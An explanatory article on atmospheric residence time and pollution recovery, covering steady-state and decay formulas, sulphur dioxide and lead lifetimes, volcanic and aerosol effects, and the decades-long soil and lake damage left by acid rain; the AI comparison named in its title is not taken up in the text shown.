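# Atmospheric residence time and how quickly pollution harms reverse, with the question of what corresponds to it for AI

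## What residence time means and how it is calculated

Atmospheric residence time is the average time that a molecule or particle of a substance spends in the air before something removes it. Atmospheric scientists use it to calculate how much of a pollutant the air will hold at a given rate of emission. People also use it to explain why, once the source stops, some pollution clears in days and some stays for thousands of years.

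In August 2003, a blackout that hit more than 100 power plants in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada let researchers observe how quickly short-lived pollution can clear. *The 2003 North American electrical blackout* (Marufu, Taubman and colleagues, 2004) reports measurements taken from a light aircraft over central Pennsylvania about 24 hours into the blackout. Levels of sulphur dioxide, an irritant gas that comes mainly from burning coal, were over 90% lower than over the same town on a day of similar weather the summer before, and visibility was better by more than 40 kilometres. Hansen and colleagues challenged the result in print. *Reply to comment by D. A. Hansen et al* (Doddridge, Stehr and Dickerson, 2005) answered that the team had not relied on that one pair of days, because it had also compared air inside the blackout area with air outside it.

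Carbon dioxide is among the slowest pollutants to leave the air. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, estimates in the glossary to its 2021 report that 15 to 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide will stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, and 10 to 25% for about 10,000 years, roughly twice as long as writing has existed.

### The one-reservoir model

The usual calculation treats the atmosphere as a single reservoir, a bounded store through which a substance passes. A source adds the substance and a sink removes it. For a gas from a chimney, the sinks might be rain, a chemical reaction in sunlight, or contact with the ground. The burden is the total amount of the substance in the reservoir at a given moment.

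Two Stockholm meteorologists, Bolin and Rodhe (1973), in *A note on the concepts of age distribution and transit time*, set out the definitions that the field still uses. They assumed a steady state, in which as much of the substance enters each day as leaves, and divided the burden B by the rate of removal L:

τ = B ÷ L

This ratio is the turnover time. Bolin and Rodhe showed that in steady state it equals the average time molecules have spent in the reservoir when they leave, which is the literal residence time. IUPAC's international chemistry glossary defines *residence time* using the production rate instead of the removal rate, which gives the same value when the two rates are equal.

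The equality is useful because researchers can estimate a burden and a removal rate, but nobody can time individual molecules. Rodhe, in *Modeling Biogeochemical Cycles*, a textbook chapter from 2000, adds that residence time and average transport speed together give the distance a substance travels. At a wind speed of 5 metres a second, a gas with a residence time of 2 days covers about 860 kilometres.

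Since removal equals emissions E in steady state, the formula also gives the burden that a steady source will build up:

B = E × τ

If a region emits 100 tonnes of a gas a day and the gas has a residence time of 2 days, the amount in the air levels off at 200 tonnes. At the same emission rate, a gas with a residence time of 10 days levels off at 1,000 tonnes.

Researchers also work backwards from a gas's lifetime and measured abundance to check past emissions. Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues (2026), in *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes*, re-estimated the lifetimes of four chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These are industrial gases that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. For two of them, CFC-13 and CFC-115, the new estimates were 366 and 404 years, each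 about 260 years shorter than earlier ones. A gas that disappears faster needs larger emissions to reach the measured abundance, so the team concluded that factories may have released more of both gases than previously thought.

The steady-state formula is only a guide for gases this persistent, because they take several residence times to reach a steady state. Rodhe gives the example of sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas with a turnover time of about 3,000 years. For now it accumulates in the atmosphere, and removal hardly affects the amount there.

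### What happens after the source stops

The course of the decay depends on how the sink works. The simplest assumption is that it removes a fixed fraction of whatever is there. A sink that takes 100 tonnes a day from a burden of 1,000 tonnes will then take only 50 a day once the burden is down to 500. In symbols:

dB/dt = E − B/τ

With E at zero, the burden decays exponentially from its starting value B₀:

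B(t) = B₀ e^(−t/τ)

Under this assumption, the residence time τ is also the e-folding time, the time in which the burden falls to about 37% of its starting value. The burden halves in 0.69 τ, which is its half-life, and falls to 1% in 4.6 τ.

The table gives the results for three residence times. Two days is about right for sulphur dioxide, and 10 days for fine particles. The third, 52 years, is about right for CFC-11, which was once common in foams and refrigerators. Tuffnell and colleagues list its stratospheric lifetime as 55 years, give or take 22%.

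| Residence time τ | Time to fall to a half | Time to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.4 days | 9 days |
| 10 days | 7 days | 46 days |
| 52 years | 36 years | 240 years |

The last column matters for any pollutant that does harm at low concentrations. Half of the CFC-11 is gone after 36 years, but it takes another two centuries to fall to 1% of the original amount.

If emissions drop to a lower level E₁ instead of stopping, the burden moves towards its new steady state, E₁ × τ, at the same pace:

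B(t) = E₁τ + (B₀ − E₁τ) e^(−t/τ)

The formula doesn't fit the blackout flight well. Power plants upwind of the Pennsylvania measurements were still emitting 34% of their normal sulphur dioxide. At that rate, and with a residence time of 2 days, the formula leaves 74% of the gas in the air after 24 hours, but the aircraft found less than 10%. Wind probably explains much of the gap. The air over central Pennsylvania on the second day had blown in from elsewhere, past power plants that were mostly idle. For a reservoir as small as one town's air, wind counts as a sink, even though it only carries the gas somewhere else. That still doesn't explain why the gas fell by over 90% when emissions fell by 66%. Marufu and colleagues also noticed this, and suggested that the usual estimates of power-plant emissions were too low or that models were missing some chemistry. They had no emissions data from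 Canada.

The table leaves out carbon dioxide because the gas doesn't follow the formula. Dividing its burden by its removal rate gives only about 4 years, according to the IPCC glossary, because it passes quickly between the air, the sea and living things. But much of what leaves the air soon returns, so a row based on 4 years would wrongly show less than 1% left after 20 years.

### Half-life, age and perturbation lifetime

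The half-life and the e-folding time describe the same rate of decay with different numbers. In Rodhe's example, uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years and an average residence time of 6.5 billion years. Mistaking a residence time for a half-life makes a pollutant look 44% more persistent than it is.

Residence time is easily confused with average age. A molecule's age is the time since it entered the reservoir. The average age describes the molecules in the air now, while the residence time describes molecules at the moment they leave. Bolin and Rodhe compared this with the population of Sweden, where a newborn could then expect to live about 70 years, which corresponds to the residence time, and the average age of the living was about 35. The confusion comes partly from terminology, since Bolin and Rodhe note that an earlier researcher, Eriksson, had used "residence time" for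 what they preferred to call average age.

Whether the average age is below, equal to or above the residence time depends on how much leaves early. In Sweden few people die young, so the average age of the population is below the average age at death. Similarly, little of the debris that nuclear tests throw high into the stratosphere leaves early, because it has to sink a long way before anything can remove it. If every molecule has the same chance of removal each day, however long it has been there, the average age equals the residence time and the decay is exponential.

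The average age can also be larger than the average residence time. Bolin and Rodhe's example is sulphur dioxide from a city. Much of it reacts quickly near the source, where the air is full of other pollutants, while the part that escapes into cleaner air lasts much longer. The molecules that react quickly make the average residence time short, but the gas in the air at any moment consists largely of molecules that escaped, so its average age is higher.

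Bolin and Rodhe's steady-state equations imply that, if the sinks go on working as before, the share of the burden still present a week after the source stops equals the share that was already more than a week old when it stopped. The average time left for the molecules in the air when the source stops is therefore their average age, not their residence time. In a formal example from Bolin and Rodhe, half the molecules leave with an e-folding time of 0.25 and the other half with one of 2.5. If those are days, the residence time is 1.4 days and the average age is 2.3 days, so using the residence time to predict recovery would be too optimistic.

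Residence time also depends on which flows count as removal. Scientists often quote about 10 days for water vapour, which they get by dividing the amount of vapour in the air by the rainfall rate. But a great many water molecules leave the sea surface and go straight back to it without becoming rain, and including them makes the average stay considerably shorter. Neither figure is wrong as long as it is clear which flows it includes.

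Some pollutants slow their own removal. For these, the perturbation lifetime is the time an added amount takes to fall to about 37% of its original size, with that feedback included. Methane is the standard example. Extra methane uses up some of the hydroxyl, a very reactive molecule that destroys methane in the air, so all the methane lasts longer. The IPCC's *Consequences for Lifetimes* (2007) gives methane an ordinary lifetime of 8.7 years and a perturbation lifetime of 12 years.

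### When one number is enough

All these quantities are equal if the sink removes the substance in proportion to the amount present, and at the same rate everywhere. *A perspective on time* (Prather and Holmes, 2013) sets a stricter condition. The budget ratio and the decay time have to agree only when there is one substance in one box, with a linear removal process that doesn't change over time. *Atmospheric Lifetimes and Time-Scales*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, gives the radioactive gas radon as a clear example, because radon atoms decay at the same rate everywhere, whether at the ground, at the poles or in the stratosphere.

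Hardly any pollutant has a single fixed lifetime. Nitrogen oxides, which come from engines and power plants, last less than a day in the lower part of the troposphere (the layer of air next to the ground) and more than five days in its upper part. An aircraft that emits a tonne at altitude therefore adds more to the burden than a lorry that emits a tonne on the road. The overall lifetime of nitrogen oxides depends on the pattern of emissions.

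A single residence time describes a gas better if the air mixes the gas thoroughly before much of it disappears. Every molecule then reaches the sink about equally often, wherever it was emitted. The IPCC section puts the dividing line at a lifetime of about half a year, and most greenhouse gases last much longer. The IPCC glossary gives CFC-11 as an example of a simple case, although people release it at the ground and only sunlight in the stratosphere destroys it. So the 52-year figure in the table above describes a real decay curve more closely than the 2-day figure, which averages over very different places and weather conditions.

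The burden divided by the loss reliably converts a rate of emission into a burden. It has units of time, so people read it as a time scale, but Prather (2007), in *Lifetimes and time scales in atmospheric chemistry*, writes that "it is most often not a true time scale of the system".

### The argument from residence time to recovery

The common explanation of why some pollution harms reverse quickly and others slowly makes exactly the step that Prather warns about, and then one more. Written out, it runs:

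1. The source stops.
2. What is in the air then decays at a fixed rate, which the residence time gives.
3. The harm follows the amount in the air.

Therefore residence time sets the pace of recovery.

The table can be read as a timetable for the harm as well as for the gas if all three premises are true, but each can fail. After a factory closes, stock already made and held in products or equipment, called a bank, can go on leaking. Some gases, such as carbon dioxide, do not decay at a fixed rate. A lake or a climate also has a response time, the time it takes to recover after the pollutant has fallen. Prather mentions that the particles from large volcanic eruptions mostly leave the air within a couple of years, while the brief cooling they cause shows up as dips in global sea level that last about a decade.

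Negotiators under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, relied on this argument when they considered methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to fumigate fields and harvested crops. Some of the gas reaches the stratosphere, where it breaks down and releases bromine, which destroys ozone. Methyl bromide has a residence time of 1.75 years in Prather's model. The negotiators inferred that cutting it would bring the ozone back within a few years, which Prather calls "false reasoning".

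The gas itself behaves more or less as they expected. When all emissions stop in the model, it declines with an e-folding time of 1.75 years at first and 2.1 years later, as the slow exchange of air with the stratosphere begins to control the rate. The ozone loss, however, depends on the bromine at high altitude. After a single release at the ground, the bromine at 20 kilometres takes about six years to peak, then falls with an e-folding time of 4.5 years. In a simpler version of the model that Prather and Holmes built, the gas has a lifetime of about one year, but the ozone loss continues for more than five.

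The figure of 1.75 years correctly measures how much harm a tonne of methyl bromide does, but the negotiators read it as a measure of timing. Multiplying it by the steady-state level of bromine gives exactly the total bromine exposure that a release will cause over all the years that follow.

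## Sulphur dioxide and lead particles leave the air within days or weeks

Sulphur dioxide and fine lead particles are the usual examples of pollutants that clear quickly. Near the ground, sulphur dioxide lasts a few hours to about three days. Fine lead particles last a few days to a few weeks, typically about a week. The second premise of the argument from residence time, that the amount in the air decays at a rate set by the residence time, is close to true for both. But most of the sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate particles before it reaches the ground, and these stay in the air longer than the gas.

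### How sulphur dioxide leaves the air

Some of the gas reaches the surface unchanged. Turbulence carries it down to soil, leaves and water, which absorb it. This process is dry deposition, and researchers express its speed as a deposition velocity, as though the gas sank steadily. Lee, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *SO2 emissions and lifetimes*, put the velocity at 0.4 centimetres a second or slower. If the pollution mixes through a layer of air 1,000 metres deep, the lifetime against dry deposition alone is

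1,000 m ÷ 0.004 m/s = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days.

Chemical reactions are usually faster. In daylight, hydroxyl, which also destroys methane, attaches to sulphur dioxide, and oxygen and water vapour then turn the product into sulphuric acid. The acid hardly evaporates, so it condenses on nearby particles or forms new ones, which hold the sulphur as sulphate.

The gas also dissolves in cloud droplets, where hydrogen peroxide or ozone oxidises it to sulphate. If the cloud rains, the sulphate falls with the drops. Many clouds evaporate instead, and each droplet leaves a sulphate particle behind.

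Because these processes run at the same time, their rates add:

1/τ = 1/τ_c + 1/τ_d

Here τ_c is the lifetime against chemical reactions and τ_d the lifetime against deposition. Chen, van der A and colleagues (2025), in *SO2 emissions derived from TROPOMI observations over India using a flux-divergence method*, applied the formula to cloud-free air. For the Indian winter, they calculated lifetimes of 31 hours for chemistry and 62 hours for dry deposition, which combine to about 21 hours. Their own average, calculated separately for each map square, is 19 hours. Slinn (1978), in *Relationships Between Removal Processes and Residence Times for Atmospheric Pollutants*, compared combining lifetimes to combining electrical resistors in parallel. The combined lifetime is always shorter than the shortest individual one, so Slinn advised researchers to concentrate on measuring the fastest process.

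Makroum, Jöckel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of atmospheric sulfur dioxide simulated with the EMAC (version 2.55)*, tracked all the sulphur in a global model. The model's emissions for 2010 were 103 million tonnes of sulphur, including emissions from volcanoes and plankton. Rain and snow brought down 56% of the sulphur that reached the surface, dry deposition 35%, and the settling of larger particles 9%. About 22 million tonnes, a fifth of the emissions, reached the surface as unreacted sulphur dioxide.

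### Why particle size matters for lead

Reactions in the air cannot destroy lead, so it leaves only when rain or dry deposition removes the particles that carry it. *Potential for Human Exposure*, a chapter in the profile of lead by the US health agency ATSDR, gives an average residence time of 10 days and lists fallout from the air as the largest source of lead in soil.

How long a particle stays in the air depends mainly on its size. Gravity clears coarse dust but has almost no effect on fine dust, because the speed at which a small sphere falls through still air grows roughly with the square of its diameter. A sphere as dense as water and 100 micrometres across (about the width of a hair) falls 1,000 metres in a little over an hour. A sphere of 10 micrometres takes about 4 days, and one of 1 micrometre takes about 11 months. Lead compounds are denser and fall faster, but their fall times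 vary just as much with size.

The very smallest particles do not last long either. Air molecules knock them about until they hit a larger particle and stick to it. Slinn treats this as an important sink for particles with a radius below 0.1 micrometres, and gravity as important above 1 micrometre. Neither process removes particles between these sizes well, so they stay in the air until rain removes them. Slinn expects that cloud droplets can form on nearly all of them after only a few hours in the air, so rain can remove them without a falling drop hitting them. Even particles that repel water at first soon pick up enough other material to become wettable.

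Much airborne lead is in this size range, because exhaust pipes and smelters release it as hot vapour that condenses into fine particles. Lead-210, a natural radioactive form of lead, is also mostly on fine particles. *Measurement of 210Pb, 210Po, and 210Bi, in size-fractionated atmospheric aerosols* reports that, in samples from several North American sites, 63 to 97% of the lead-210 was on particles smaller than 2 micrometres, although those particles made up only 23 to 67% of the total particle mass.

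### Measuring the lifetime of sulphur dioxide

Lee and colleagues estimated the lifetime of sulphur dioxide using flights over the mid-Atlantic United States in the summers of 1995 to 2005. An aircraft measured the gas while spiralling between the ground and about 3 kilometres over small airports. The team used the measurements to work out how much sulphur dioxide was over the region, then divided that amount by the emission rate to get a lifetime of 19 hours, plus or minus 7 hours. The calculation assumes that the gas disappears before the wind can carry much of it out of the region. The pilots flew only in daytime and when forecasters expected smog, but selecting similar days in a chemistry model changed the lifetime by less than 3 hours.

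For the other seasons, Lee and colleagues used readings from 14 ground stations. Emissions in the eastern United States vary by less than 20% over the year, so if there is more of the gas in the air in winter, it must be removed more slowly. The team corrected the readings for the depth of the mixed layer and scaled the summer lifetime accordingly, which gave 58 hours for winter, with an uncertainty of 20 hours. Any error in the summer figure carries over into the winter one. A longer lifetime in winter makes sense, since both oxidation by hydroxyl and oxidation in clouds slow down then.

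| Place and method | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern United States, aircraft and ground stations (Lee and colleagues) | 19 hours | 58 hours |
| Eastern United States, chemistry model (Lee and colleagues) | 13 hours | 48 hours |
| India, cloud-free air, hydroxyl and dry deposition only (Chen and colleagues) | 12 hours | 19 hours |
| India, forecasting model with clouds and rain (Chen and colleagues) | 9.5 hours | 25.5 hours |

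Winter makes less difference in India, and least in the south, because hydroxyl stays plentiful all year near the equator.

The calculation for the 2003 blackout used a residence time of 2 days. Using the summer figure of 19 hours instead lowers the calculated share of sulphur dioxide left after a day from 74% to 53%. Aircraft measurements showed less than 10% left, so faster removal explains only part of the difference between the calculation and the measurements.

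Satellites allow a more direct measurement. Sulphur dioxide absorbs ultraviolet light, so satellite instruments can measure how much of the gas lies above each patch of ground from how much of that light is missing. *Lifetimes and emissions of SO2 from point sources estimated from OMI* (Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues, 2015) combined such measurements with wind data around about 50 large US sources and fitted a curve to the plumes. If the wind blows at 20 kilometres an hour and the amount of gas falls to 37% over 120 kilometres, for example, the decay time is 6 hours. The real plumes had decay times of between 4 and 12 hours, and the emissions estimated from the same curves agreed well with the reported ones.

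These times are shorter than those from the aircraft, probably for two reasons. Gas that has spread too thinly for the instrument to detect counts as gone, and the satellite passes in the early afternoon, when hydroxyl is near its daily peak. Fioletov and colleagues call "decay time" the more accurate term.

Analysts use the lifetime of sulphur dioxide to estimate emissions from satellite data, so the lifetime they choose affects the result. Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues (2023), in *Version 2 of the global catalogue of large anthropogenic and volcanic SO2*, list 759 sources, including 477 power plants and 74 smelters. They estimate each source's emissions by dividing the mass of gas near it by a lifetime of 6 hours. Because they use the same lifetime for every source, the catalogue cannot show whether smelter plumes decay differently from those of power stations. If the true lifetime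 at a site is 12 hours, the method gives twice its actual emissions. For 92 large sources in India, the catalogue gives about 5.2 million tonnes a year, whereas Chen and colleagues, using longer local lifetimes, get 2.9 million. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the lifetime probably explains much of the difference.

### Radioactive lead as a clock

For particles, researchers can use a clock that nature supplies. Soil gives off radon, which decays within days, through some short-lived steps, into lead-210. The new lead atoms stick to fine particles. Lead-210 has a half-life of 22 years and decays into bismuth-210, which has a half-life of 5 days. Fresh lead-210 has no bismuth with it, and the longer the particle stays in the air, the more bismuth builds up. If the air is in a steady state and every particle has the same chance of removal each day, the bismuth's radioactivity divided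 by the lead's is

R = τ ÷ (τ + 7.2 days)

where τ is the residence time of the particles and 7.2 days is the e-folding time of bismuth-210. If the bismuth is half as radioactive as the lead, the residence time is 7.2 days.

Bondietti and Papastefanou (1991), in *Mean residence times of atmospheric aerosols in the boundary layer*, measured both substances in surface air over a year. They concluded that particles of about 0.3 micrometres stay in the air for 8 days, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.53. *Radon-222, 210Pb, 210Bi, and 210Po profiles and aerosol residence times* reports measurements up to 16 kilometres above the United States and gives an average residence time of less than 7 days for the troposphere. Caesium from the 1986 Chernobyl accident provides a check that does not depend on radon. Its concentration in the air fell exponentially, with a residence time of 7 days.

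*Determination of the mean aerosol residence times in the atmosphere* (Długosz-Lisiecka and Bem, 2012) reports residence times from 1 to 25 days in samples from two summers in the Polish city of Łódź. Weather must explain some of that spread, since rain can remove a particle on its first day. The method may explain some of it too. The Łódź team also used polonium-210, the next step in the decay chain, and had to correct for polonium that didn't come from radon in the air. Soil dust, for example, carries polonium that built up in the ground, which makes the particles look older than they are.

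The clock measures age, which can differ from residence time. Still, a residence time of a week, give or take a few days, fits most of the evidence for fine particles in the lower atmosphere. ATSDR's estimate of 10 days for lead is at the upper end of that range.

### Sulphate lasts longer in the stratosphere

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, threw 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The sulphate that formed there had an e-folding time of about a year, compared with about a week for sulphate near the ground, because the stratosphere has no rain. Particles stay there until they sink or slow air currents carry them down into the troposphere, where rain can remove them within days. In the Łódź measurements, residence times in the lower stratosphere were between these two values, at 103 to 205 days.

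Sulphur dioxide itself also lasts longer in the stratosphere. SACS, a service that uses satellite data to issue alerts about volcanic plumes, gives the gas a lifetime there of several weeks. Makroum and colleagues tested the effect of height by modelling the 2019 eruption of Raikoke, a volcano in the Russian Far East. They ran the model twice, each time with about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Over the following week, the total fell by about 0.10 million tonnes a day when 69% of the gas went into the stratosphere, and by 0.14 million when only 43% did. Satellite data showed an even slower decline of about 0.08 million tonnes a day, which the model came close to only after the team added gas from a second volcano, Ulawun in Papua New Guinea.

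Pinatubo could cool the whole planet, by about half a degree in the following year, because its sulphur stayed in the air longer than sulphur in the troposphere does. Its sulphur dioxide contained 7.5 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur. The troposphere holds only about 2 million tonnes at any moment, given emissions of 103 million tonnes a year and a residence time of one week. People emitted far more sulphur in 1991 than the volcano did, but rain kept removing it.

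### Air quality follows emissions

When a pollutant has a short residence time, the amount in the air depends almost entirely on recent emissions. Between 1990 and 2012, reported emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by 78% in the United States and by 58% in Canada. In *Multi-source SO2 emission retrievals and consistency of satellite and surface measurements*, Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues (2017) checked whether the amount in the air had fallen too. They used each plant's reported emissions to calculate how much of the gas a satellite should detect over each part of the eastern United States and south-eastern Canada. Satellite measurements from 2005 to 2015 closely matched these calculations, with a correlation of 0.91 and no sign that gas had built up from earlier years.

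The same arithmetic applies when emissions rise. The burden completes 95% of its rise to the new level in three residence times, which is a little over two days for sulphur dioxide in summer and a month for particles with a 10-day residence time. If a power station switches off the equipment that cleans its exhaust, the region's air returns to its earlier level of pollution within the week, regardless of how many years it had been clean.

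Lead levels in the air rose just as abruptly in Los Angeles in January 2025, when wildfires burned many older houses. HealthDay's *LA Wildfires Spewed Lead Into Atmosphere* (2025), covering a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports lead levels of up to 110 times normal at a monitor about 14 miles from one of the fires. The high levels lasted about three days, which is shorter than the residence time of fine particles, presumably because the wind carried the smoke away from the monitor before the particles came down.

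A short residence time also limits how far pollution travels. In a wind of 5 metres a second, sulphur dioxide travels about 340 kilometres in its summer lifetime and 1,000 in its winter lifetime, and particles travel 3,000 in a week. The distance mattered diplomatically in the 1970s, because acid rain was damaging Scandinavian lakes and several countries could have been the source. Slinn divided the sulphur in the troposphere, roughly 4 million tonnes, by emissions of roughly 200 million tonnes a year and got a residence time of a week, uncertain by a factor of 2 to 4. He wrote that Britain contributed little to the problem if the true figure was a few days, but that even the United States contributed if it was several weeks.

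### Losing the cooling that sulphate provides

Sulphate particles also have the useful side effect of cooling the Earth. They reflect sunlight, and they make clouds brighter by giving water more surfaces to condense on. By 2019, particles from human activity, mainly sulphate, were keeping the Earth's surface about 0.4°C cooler than it would otherwise have been. This cooling masks part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but when the emissions stop, it disappears as quickly as the harm from sulphate does.

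East Asia's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by about 20 million tonnes a year, or 75%, mostly because China has cut its own steeply since the early 2010s. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, used eight climate models to estimate the effect on temperature. They ran each model ten times with weak air-quality policy everywhere and ten times with strong policy in East Asia alone. Once emissions in the two sets of runs differed by 20 million tonnes a year, the runs with strong policy were on average 0.07°C warmer globally, with a spread between models of ±0.05°C.

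That is small, but enough to show up in the rate of warming. After filtering out natural swings such as El Niño, Samset and colleagues found that the world warmed by 0.18°C per decade from 1980 to 2009 and by about 0.25°C per decade from 2010 to 2023. The East Asian clean-up could account for as much as 0.05°C per decade in the later period, which is most of the difference. They call this an upper limit because it assumes that the cuts have already had their full warming effect.

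The models disagree a good deal. One warmed by 0.15°C, while another cooled by 0.02°C. According to the study, much of the disagreement comes from low clouds over the eastern North Pacific, downwind of China, which respond to the particles much more strongly in some models than in others. Earlier, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used a single model and estimated 0.12°C of warming for the Northern Hemisphere. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size could easily be half or double the central estimate.

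The effect of the 2020 shipping rule is less certain. That year the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, sharply lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, which cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by about 80%, or 9 million tonnes a year. According to Samset and colleagues, studies put the extra energy that the Earth absorbs as a result at 0.05 to 0.10 watts per square metre. The models that could supply a comparable figure for East Asia gave 0.06 to 0.21. Researchers still dispute how much the shipping rule warmed the surface between 2020 and 2023, and whether that warming is detectable. If the ratio of warming to absorbed energy is about the same as for East Asia, the rule would add only a few hundredths of a degree, less than the normal year-to-year variation.

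East Asia now has less than 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year left to cut, so this source of extra warming should weaken. Sulphate is gone within weeks of a cut, but the temperature takes longer to respond. Samset and colleagues cite simulations of a sudden and lasting cut in which most of the warming took up to two years to appear and the rest developed over decades.

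## Soil, water and dust keep the harm going after the air clears

Rain washes sulphate and lead out of the air and into another reservoir, usually the soil. Sulphur dioxide and fine lead particles leave the air within days or weeks, but soil can hold sulphur for decades and lead for centuries. Much of the harm happens in the soil, in the lakes and streams it drains into, or in people who swallow or breathe its dust. The third premise of the argument from residence time is false for these harms, because they don't follow the amount in the air.

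### A two-reservoir example

If a soil loses a fixed fraction k of its lead each year, its response time is 1/k, the time the lead takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amount (its e-folding time). In *Forest Floor Lead Changes from 1980 to 2011*, Richardson and Friedland (2014) studied 16 sites in the north-eastern United States. They estimated response times for lead in the forest floor, the layer of litter and decaying leaves on top of the mineral soil, of 29 years where the soil is warmer and 61 years where it is colder.

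The same study gives enough numbers for a worked example. In the late 1970s about 350 grams of lead fell on each hectare every year, mostly from petrol. By the mid-1990s it was 6.5 grams, or 98% less. Let A be the lead in the air above one hectare, S the lead in its forest floor, and E the emissions:

dA/dt = E − A/τ

dS/dt = A/τ − S/T

Here τ is the residence time in the air, say 7 days, and T is the response time of the forest floor. The term A/τ appears twice because the forest floor gains whatever the air loses. In steady state, the same 350 grams of lead pass through both reservoirs each year, so the amount in each is proportional to the time lead spends there. The air holds about 7 grams, and the forest floor, with a response time of 29 years, holds about 10 kilograms. The real forest floors also held an average of 10 kilograms in 1980, but the close match is partly luck because deposition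 had not been steady.

The table shows what happens if emissions fall overnight to the level of the mid-1990s, starting from 10 kilograms in both kinds of soil.

| Time after the cut | Air above the hectare | Forest floor, T = 29 years | Forest floor, T = 61 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.7 g | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| 1 month | 0.2 g | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| 10 years | 0.1 g | 7.1 kg | 8.5 kg |
| 30 years | 0.1 g | 3.7 kg | 6.3 kg |
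| 100 years | 0.1 g | 0.5 kg | 2.3 kg |

Doubling the residence time in the air would delay the fall in airborne pollution by a few weeks and add only about 7 grams to the 10 kilograms in the soil.

The real forest floors kept more lead than the example suggests. Averaged over the 16 sites, they held 10 kilograms a hectare in 1980 and 11 in 2011, with wide margins of error. The concentration fell by more than half, but the forest floor also became heavier, which diluted the lead. The change varied widely between regions. At the three Pennsylvania sites, which are all warm, the amount fell from between 5 and 14 kilograms a hectare to 2 or less. Richardson and Friedland found that at the western and central sites, most of the lead lost from the forest floor had moved into the mineral soil underneath.

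### How acid rain strips the soil

Acid rain does much of its damage by removing calcium and magnesium from the soil. Both are positively charged and held by negatively charged soil particles. Hydrogen ions from the rain displace them, and sulphate from the rain carries them off in the drainage water. At first, this exchange neutralises the acid before it reaches the lake downstream. As the calcium runs low, more of the acid gets through, along with aluminium it has dissolved from the soil, which is toxic to fish.

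Only the slow weathering of rock can replace most of the lost calcium. In *A century of change*, Likens, Buso and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the losses since 1900 at Hubbard Brook, a New Hampshire research forest with one of the longest records of stream chemistry. Acid rain there peaked around 1970. Over the century, it stripped as much calcium as two experiments in which researchers cut down all the trees in a valley and used herbicide to prevent regrowth.

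Many soils are still losing calcium. *Soil solution in Swiss forest stands* reports that water carried calcium out of the soil faster than weathering supplied it on 35 of 41 plots. Even with calcium from the air included, 16 plots were losing more than they gained.

Soil also stores the sulphate itself and releases it when less arrives from the air. *The Bear Brook Watershed in Maine* reports an experiment in which researchers acidified a whole stream catchment for decades and then stopped. Within two years, nitrate in the stream fell from about 39 to 5 microequivalents per litre (a unit that counts electric charges). Sulphate fell only from 147 to 126, and at that rate it will take many decades to return to its earlier level. Both changes followed the same halt, so the difference must come from the soil, which stores sulphate but hardly holds nitrate.

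### Lakes, streams and forests since the sulphur cuts

Austria cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 95% between 1980 and 2013, compared with 78% in the United States. Sulphate in lakes and rivers has also fallen, but by less. The Norwegian Institute for Water Research analysed almost 20 years of data from 170 sites in acid-sensitive parts of Europe and North America and found declines of up to 60% in some regions.

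Falling sulphate does not make a lake less acidic by the same amount. What matters is the acid neutralising capacity, which chemists can calculate as a difference:

acid neutralising capacity = calcium, magnesium and other base cations − sulphate, nitrate and chloride

If sulphate falls by 50 units and calcium and magnesium together fall by 40, the lake's capacity to neutralise acid rises by only 10. Futter, Valinia and colleagues (2014) found roughly this problem in Sweden, where they followed 36 lakes from 1987 to 2012 for *Long-term trends in water chemistry of acid-sensitive Swedish lakes show slow recovery*. Sulphate declined, but so did the base cations, and many of the lakes were still acidified at the end. The team suggested that they might never return to their original condition.

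Lake water in the Adirondack Mountains of New York improved well before the fish did. *Response of fish assemblages to declining acidic deposition in Adirondack Mountain lakes* reports that the average neutralising capacity of 43 lakes rose from 3 to 30 microequivalents per litre between 1984 and 2012. A 2016 analysis, *Response of fish assemblages to decreasing acid deposition in Adirondack Mountain lakes*, found no widespread recovery of brook trout or of fish communities in those lakes. It attributes this to the water having become habitable only recently and to the time fish need to return to lakes from which their species has disappeared.

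Newer results from Adirondack streams are more encouraging. US Geological Survey researchers sampled 42 streams for *Fish-assemblage and water-quality recovery with declining acidic deposition in Adirondack mountain streams* (2025). Brook trout now live in 33, according to MidCurrent's *Adirondack Brook Trout Are Recolonizing Streams Lost to Acid Rain* (2026), and more than half had no trout in the mid-1980s. Trout may reach streams more easily than isolated lakes, so these results don't show that the lakes have recovered as much. The state lists about 100 Adirondack lakes as impaired by acid rain, and Adirondack Explorer, a regional magazine, reports that some will not recover within a human lifetime.

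A recovering stream can be a sign that the soil is getting worse. *Forest recovery after deforestation is fueled by mineral weathering* (Bernhardt et al., 2025) compares three neighbouring valleys at Hubbard Brook. Loggers cleared one in 1983 and 1984, researchers spread calcium silicate over another in 1999, and the third served as the reference. All three received the same acid rain, but from 1987 the stream in the logged valley was far less acidic than the other two streams.

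The calcium that neutralised the stream came from the ground under the new trees. The trees were short of phosphorus, which logging had removed with the timber. Their roots and the fungi on them give off acids that dissolve minerals containing phosphorus. This also releases calcium, much of which washes away. Hall (2025), in *Forests weather soil cations and lose them to streams*, warns that the stream appears to be recovering from acid rain while the forest goes on losing calcium. If acid rain returned, the soil would have less calcium to neutralise it, so the same amount of acid rain could do more damage than it did a century ago.

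Logging contributed to this result, so it doesn't measure the effect of acid rain alone. *Recovery from chronic and snowmelt acidification* reports that the soil's losses of calcium and other base cations in a Hubbard Brook catchment slowed between the early 1980s and 2011, as the simple account predicts.

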